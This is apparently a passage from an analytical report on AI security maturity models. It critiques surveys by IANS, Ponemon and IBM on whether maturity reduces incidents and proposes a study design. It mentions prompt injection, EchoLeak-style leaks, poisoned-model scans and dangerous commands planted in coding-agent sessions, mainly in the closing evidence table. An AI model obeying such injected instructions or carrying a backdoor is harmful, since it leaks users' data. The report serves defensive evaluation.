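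Restricting what an assistant reads makes it safer but less useful. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's repairs to Copilot included options to keep outside messages out of some of its answers. The hardship assistant can't work that way, because it has to read customers' emails. If a restriction makes an approved tool too weak for the work, staff may go back to unapproved chatbots, which would replace a model risk with a human one.

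Where Microsoft can't sufficiently detect or block a harmful action, it relies on the user's consent. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that this makes the product less convenient. Extra requests also add to approval fatigue.

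## Whether higher maturity goes with fewer incidents

Companies work on their maturity scores in the hope of having fewer breaches. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study comparing AI incidents at organisations on different levels of an AI security maturity model. One reason is that SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance only released their models in May 2026, so no company has yet spent a full year at a level that either model assigned. Vendors and advisers have published surveys on closely related questions, and some say they have found an answer.

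### What security chiefs think of their own risk

*CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 113 chief information security officers that the advisory firm IANS ran with the recruitment firm Artico Search in April and May 2026. Officers with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, and those with immature programmes rated it at 7.8. The title of IANS's own summary, *AI Controls Reduce Risk. Organizational Readiness Builds Confidence* (2026), presents this link as cause and effect.

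The survey can't support that title because it recorded how people rated risk, not how many incidents they had. The person who gives the rating usually runs the programme. Someone who has spent two years building controls has good reason to believe in them, and someone who wants a bigger budget has good reason to call the risk high. These motives could produce the gap in ratings even if everyone answered honestly.

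The ratings still carry some information, because a security chief knows about near misses and forgotten accounts that no outsider sees, and a gap of 4.1 points is large. But people can only judge what they have checked. A chief who has never tried to inject an instruction into the company's AI assistant can sincerely rate the risk at 3, and according to IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, 71% of organisations had not tested their AI systems at all.

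The survey also covered confidence about managing AI risk over the next 24 months.

| | Optimistic chiefs | Pessimistic chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| Ownership of AI governance is clearly defined | 74% | 40% |
| The security chief controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |
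| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

Nick Kakolowski, who directs research at IANS, said that current risk ratings had little bearing on this confidence. That counts against the simplest sceptical explanation, that cheerful people rate everything well, because the two answers should then have been correlated. It doesn't show that the low ratings were right.

Steve Martano of Artico Search argued that the survey improves on most AI risk data because its respondents are security buyers, not vendors. That is a fair point about the respondents, but IANS itself sells advice to security leaders and advertises an AI product beside the results.

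### A survey that asked about both maturity and incidents

*Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026), by the research firm Ponemon Institute, comes closer to addressing whether higher maturity goes with fewer incidents. The institute surveyed 1,878 IT and security practitioners in November 2025 for OpenText, which sells security software. The final sample included about 3.3% of the people it approached.

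Of the respondents, 42% placed their organisation in early adoption, 37% in full adoption and 21% in the mature stage. An organisation in the mature stage has fully deployed AI in its cybersecurity work, has assessed the security risks and measures how well the AI performs. Ponemon's stages mostly measure how far a company uses AI for defence, which SANS grades under Utilize and the AISMM leaves out. A company could be in the mature stage even if its customer assistant can read every mailbox.

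Of the same respondents, 39% said their organisation had had one security incident in the past year, and 48% said more than one. These included phishing, ransomware and stolen devices, so most did not necessarily involve the organisation's AI. The published results give the maturity and incident answers separately, so readers can't tell whether the mature 21% had fewer incidents than the rest. OpenText's *Enterprises Rush into GenAI Without Security Foundations, New Ponemon Study Finds* (2026) nevertheless presents strong security foundations as critical to expanding the use of AI.

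Even a published comparison would need careful interpretation, because answers varied widely with the respondent's seniority. Supervisors and more senior staff made up 56% of respondents. Among them, 36% reported more than one incident, compared with 60% of everyone else. They were also more likely to say that the organisation had tools or processes for dealing with AI-related threats (65% compared with 35%).

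That pattern could produce a link between controls and safety where none exists. Assume that within each group, the tools make no difference to the number of incidents. Among all respondents who report having the tools, the share with more than one incident would be

(0.56 × 0.65 × 36% + 0.44 × 0.35 × 60%) ÷ (0.56 × 0.65 + 0.44 × 0.35) ≈ 43%

The same calculation for everyone else gives 50%. The whole difference came from managers reporting more controls and fewer incidents than their staff, but it would make the tools seem to prevent incidents.

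Other surveys cover security practices but not incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Google Cloud, for example, linked AI policies to the adoption of agents. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) draws on answers from more than 300 security professionals. Respondents whose organizations hadn't yet settled who was accountable for AI security were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose security chief was accountable. However, the group without settled accountability was small. Most respondents relied mainly on general security tools, so an AI system without a dedicated control isn't necessarily unprotected.

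### IBM's study of breached organisations

IBM's annual breach study is based on real breaches, which makes it more useful here than a survey of opinions. The latest edition (IBM, 2026) covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute carried out the study, and IBM, which sponsored and analysed it, sells many of the remedies that the results favour.

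More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach aimed at their AI models or applications. The most common causes were outside the model, with compromised connections, applications or plug-ins accounting for 27% and badly configured cloud services for another 27%. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI.

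The 92% means little without knowing how common such controls are. IBM gives that figure too: 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) puts the share with an AI breach at 21%, or about 126 organisations, of which some 10 had the controls. If both questions meant the same thing by access controls, the rates of AI breaches were roughly

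- with access controls: 10 ÷ 241 ≈ 4%
- without access controls: 116 ÷ 361 ≈ 32%

The eightfold difference is the most striking evidence for any AI-specific control in these surveys, but part of it may be due to hindsight. A company whose AI system has just been breached is likely to conclude that its access controls weren't "proper", while a company with the same controls and no AI breach may be satisfied with them.

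The other problem is that every organisation in the study had been breached. As a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 careful companies have an AI breach and another 10 have a different kind of breach, while among 1,000 careless companies the figures are 20 and 80. The careful companies are half as likely to have an AI breach. But a study of only the breached companies would find AI breaches at 10 of 20 careful companies and 20 of 100 careless ones, so care would seem to make AI breaches more likely. With other numbers, studying only breached companies would make care look more protective than it is, so it could also have enlarged the eightfold gap.

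The most prominent figure is that 68% of the breached organisations had no AI governance policy in place. According to ComplexDiscovery, this combines 35% with no policy and 33% still writing one. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) reports that 68% had no policy "at all", which is nearly double the true figure. We can't tell from either figure whether missing policies lead to breaches, because the study has no unbreached organisations for comparison. The organisations in the IANS survey, 66% of which had a dedicated AI policy, are not a suitable comparison group because they come from a different sample, answered a different question, and had probably been breached themselves in some cases.

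Comparing years doesn't help much either. In the previous edition, IBM (2025) reported AI breaches at 13% of organisations, and 97% of those organisations lacked AI access controls. AI breaches have since become more common. Over the same period, the share of organisations with strict approval processes for AI fell from 45% to 38%, which fits the idea that weaker governance leads to more breaches, but adversarial testing rose from 22% to 25%. IBM studies a new set of organisations each year, and companies in general now use more AI, so neither comparison isolates the effect of a control.

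IBM's cost figures compare breached organisations with one another, which suits the sample better. Breaches involving shadow AI averaged $5.39 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches. Breaches averaged $4 million at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work and $5.93 million at those that used none. In its announcement, IBM says that companies using these tools "cut breach costs" by almost $2 million. As ComplexDiscovery points out, the study doesn't adjust for the maturity of the whole security programme. A company with the money and staff to automate its defences probably contains breaches faster for other reasons too. The researchers also estimated the costs from interviews rather than financial records.

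Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a later version of the same article, adds that IBM analysed 30 factors that might raise or lower breach costs but published 20. Identity and access management was associated with costs about $226,000 lower, or 4.5% of the average cost of a breach. Without the other ten factors, readers can't tell how unusual a difference of that size is. The figure also doesn't show whether companies with identity and access management had fewer breaches.

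### A model with the improvement built in

Bello and Hastings took another approach with their maturity model for staff who use personal AI accounts at work. They calculated how risk should change from level to level, without observing any organisations. The model has seven kinds of technical control, such as data loss prevention and web gateways, and each level switches on more of them. One of its main results is a gap index, the share of the protections in existing AI frameworks that a company can't enforce on personal accounts:

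gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × share of the seven controls in place)

| Level | Controls in place | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

The gap shrinks by 90% because Bello and Hastings assumed that a full set of controls would shrink it by that much. If the controls were useless, the right number would be 0 instead of 0.90, and the gap would stay at 0.77 at every level. The model provides no way to tell which number is right.

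The overall governance score has the same weakness. On a scale of 1 to 5, it rises from 1.3 at level 1 to 4.3 at level 5. The score is weighted 30% on the share of controls in place, 30% on the gap index and 40% on estimated risk reduction. It would climb to about 2.5 even if the controls did nothing, because having controls in place raises it.

Bello and Hastings tried different weights and a range of values for one of their assumptions, and the score improved at every level each time. They acknowledge that the equations guarantee this improvement, so the tests don't confirm it. Their finding that bans barely change risk is also an assumption, since level 1 consists of a ban with no technical controls. They call the model directional, not empirical, and they leave out the effects of governance and training because they had no defensible way to estimate them.

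Such a model can still help a researcher decide what to measure. Bello and Hastings propose a laboratory test with a local language model, a simulated store of company documents and scripted employees. The test would replace the assumed leak rates with observed ones and could show that the controls fail.

### Why a safer company can report more incidents

A company can only report the incidents it notices. Suppose it has ten AI incidents in a year and detects 30% of them, so it reports three. It then improves its controls and monitoring. The next year it has five incidents and detects 80% of them, so it reports four. Reported incidents have risen by a third even though actual incidents have halved.

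In general,

reported incidents = actual incidents × detection rate

so reports fall only if incidents fall by a larger factor than detection rises. In the example, incidents fell by a factor of 2 while detection rose by a factor of about 2.7. The problem is probably worse for AI than for most systems. The victims of an attack like EchoLeak, for example, might never notice it.

Incidents can also affect maturity, as companies often improve their security because they have had a breach. In IBM's study, 64% of breached companies planned to spend more on security afterwards. A survey a year later could find a mature programme and a recent breach at the same company, and readers could wrongly conclude that the programme had failed. The opposite error is also possible, since a company that has had few or no incidents in a year may rate itself highly for that reason alone.

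Company size matters because large companies tend to have both more controls and more to attack. For example, if a bank runs 200 agents and has six incidents, while a small firm runs ten agents and has two, the bank has three times as many incidents. But per hundred agents, the bank has 3 and the small firm has 20. Agents may not be the right unit either, because one agent with access to payments is a bigger target than twenty that summarise meetings.

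Better detection makes mature companies look worse than they are, while flattering self-assessments make them look better. Nobody knows how large either effect is for AI, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

IANS, OpenText and IBM also have a commercial interest in their results, which make what they sell more attractive. This doesn't make their figures false, but it can influence which questions they ask and which comparisons they publish. Ponemon already has the answers needed to show incidents by maturity stage. Publishing that breakdown, separately for managers and staff, would take little work and would be the first direct comparison of its kind, even with a weak measure of maturity.

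### Findings from general cybersecurity

General security maturity models are far older, but the evidence for them isn't much better. *A real-world information security performance assessment using a multidimensional socio-technical approach* (Prislan, Mihelič and Bernik, 2020) reviewed earlier ways of scoring an organisation's security. Most relied on self-reported surveys, and few researchers had tested their method in real organisations.

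One of the studies they describe used the judgement of 111 internal and external auditors. Breaches of rules and weaknesses in internal controls went with worse security, as expected, but past incidents went with better security. The organisations may have learned from their incidents, or those with good security may have noticed more of them. Using incidents as a simple measure of failure would therefore have tended to rank the more secure organisations lower.

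Angst and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that hospitals that bought more security technology didn't have fewer breaches overall. Woods and Böhme, in their *SoK* paper on cyber risk, show that simple correlations between security and harm can be spurious. They propose treating a company's security as something nobody can observe directly, and estimating it from several indicators at once.

By contrast, British companies with a Cyber Essentials certificate make fewer insurance claims, although careful companies are also the most likely to apply. Woods and Seymour found more consistent evidence for individual measures, such as prompt patching, in a review they published while both worked at Coalition, a cyber insurer. Insurers have a commercial interest in this question too, but they lose money if they misjudge which controls prevent claims.

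A plausible reason why single measures predict incidents better than overall scores is that a maturity level combines controls that prevent many incidents with others that prevent few, such as a well-designed policy template. It also includes credit for documentation. If AI security follows the same pattern, which nobody has tested, the level in one category should predict related incidents better than the overall level predicts incidents in general.

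### A study that could settle the question

In a convincing study, outside assessors would first grade several hundred organisations in each dimension. They wouldn't know about past breaches, which might bias their grades. Separate researchers, who didn't know the grades, would then record incidents over the next two or three years, along with each organisation's size, industry and use of AI. The assessment would be repeated every year.

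The measure of incidents must not depend on how well the organisation detects them. Insurance claims and legally required breach notices are two possibilities, though a company that doesn't notice a breach won't file either. Researchers could also plant fake passwords in prompts and document stores, as HD Moore did with AI providers, and watch for attempts to use them. An attempt would reveal a leak even at a company with no monitoring.

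Planting harmless test attacks could measure a company's detection rate directly. If the company notices 6 of 20 tests, the rate is about 30%, and three reported incidents suggest a true total of 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10. After it improves, it might notice 16 of 20 and report four incidents, which suggests a true total of 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5. The correction recovers the real fall in incidents from the earlier example, as long as the tests are about as hard to spot as real attacks. With only 20 tests per company, the estimates would be rough, so researchers would have to pool them across many companies.

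The study would have to be large. If 10% of immature organisations and 5% of mature ones have a serious AI incident in a year, researchers need about 430 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the rates are 2% and 1%, they need about 2,300 in each. The IANS survey had 113 respondents in all, so it would have been too small even if it had counted incidents.

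Following organisations over time would show whether grades predict later incidents, but not whether raising a grade prevents them. To test that, researchers could offer every organisation expert help in raising its grade, choosing at random which half receives it in the first year and which half receives it later. Organisations in the two halves should then be similar in size, care and exposure, so any difference in incidents during the first year would probably be due to the help.

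The two parts could give different results. High grades might predict fewer incidents, even if the organisations that receive help climb a level and have as many incidents as before. In that case, the grades would help an insurer or a customer identify careful companies, but climbing the levels would be a poor way to become safer. If the help worked in only some dimensions, companies would know where to spend first.

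Researchers would find it hard to get access to organisations. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) cites an early analysis that called security inside companies an unusually sensitive research subject. That analysis mainly reported a failed attempt to collect data. Governments and insurers are better placed than academics because they already inspect organisations and can require reports. For example, Indiana's Cybertrack programme assesses the state's local governments with a single method, as CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes. A programme like this could add questions about AI and follow the same local governments for several years.

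### The evidence for each dimension

Until someone runs such a study, the case for maturity rests on evidence for its parts. In the table, evidence is experimental if researchers changed a control, or an attack on it, and measured the result. It is observational if they compared organisations that already differed, and argued if the case rests on how a control works or on single incidents. These grades describe the kind of evidence, not its strength. In Le's scheme, for example, evidence from a very different setting counts as limited, as most laboratory results would if someone used them to predict breaches at real companies.

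| Dimension | Grade | Main evidence | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security and privacy | Experimental for permission checks and differential privacy; argued for holding less data | Tests on invented documents; attempts to extract VaultGemma's training text | Leaks from test systems |
| Model security and integrity | Experimental for injection defences and backdoor scanners; argued for signing and registries | Adaptive attacks on published defences; scans of deliberately poisoned models | Attack success and detection rates in tests |
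| Infrastructure security | Observational for hardening and patching; argued for agents' credentials and the protection of weights | Insurers' comparisons of customers; the LiteLLM compromises | Incidents and insurance claims, mostly from before agents were common |
| Governance and compliance | Observational for general security; argued for AI policies and inventories | US hospitals; Cyber Essentials certificates | Breaches and insurance claims, not specific to AI |
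| Human factors | Experimental for phishing training and approval requests; argued for passkeys and call-back checks | The hospital training trial; dangerous commands planted in Claude Code sessions | Clicks and approvals, not breaches |
| AI security maturity as a whole | Observational, for perceived risk only | The IANS survey | Security chiefs' ratings of their own risk |
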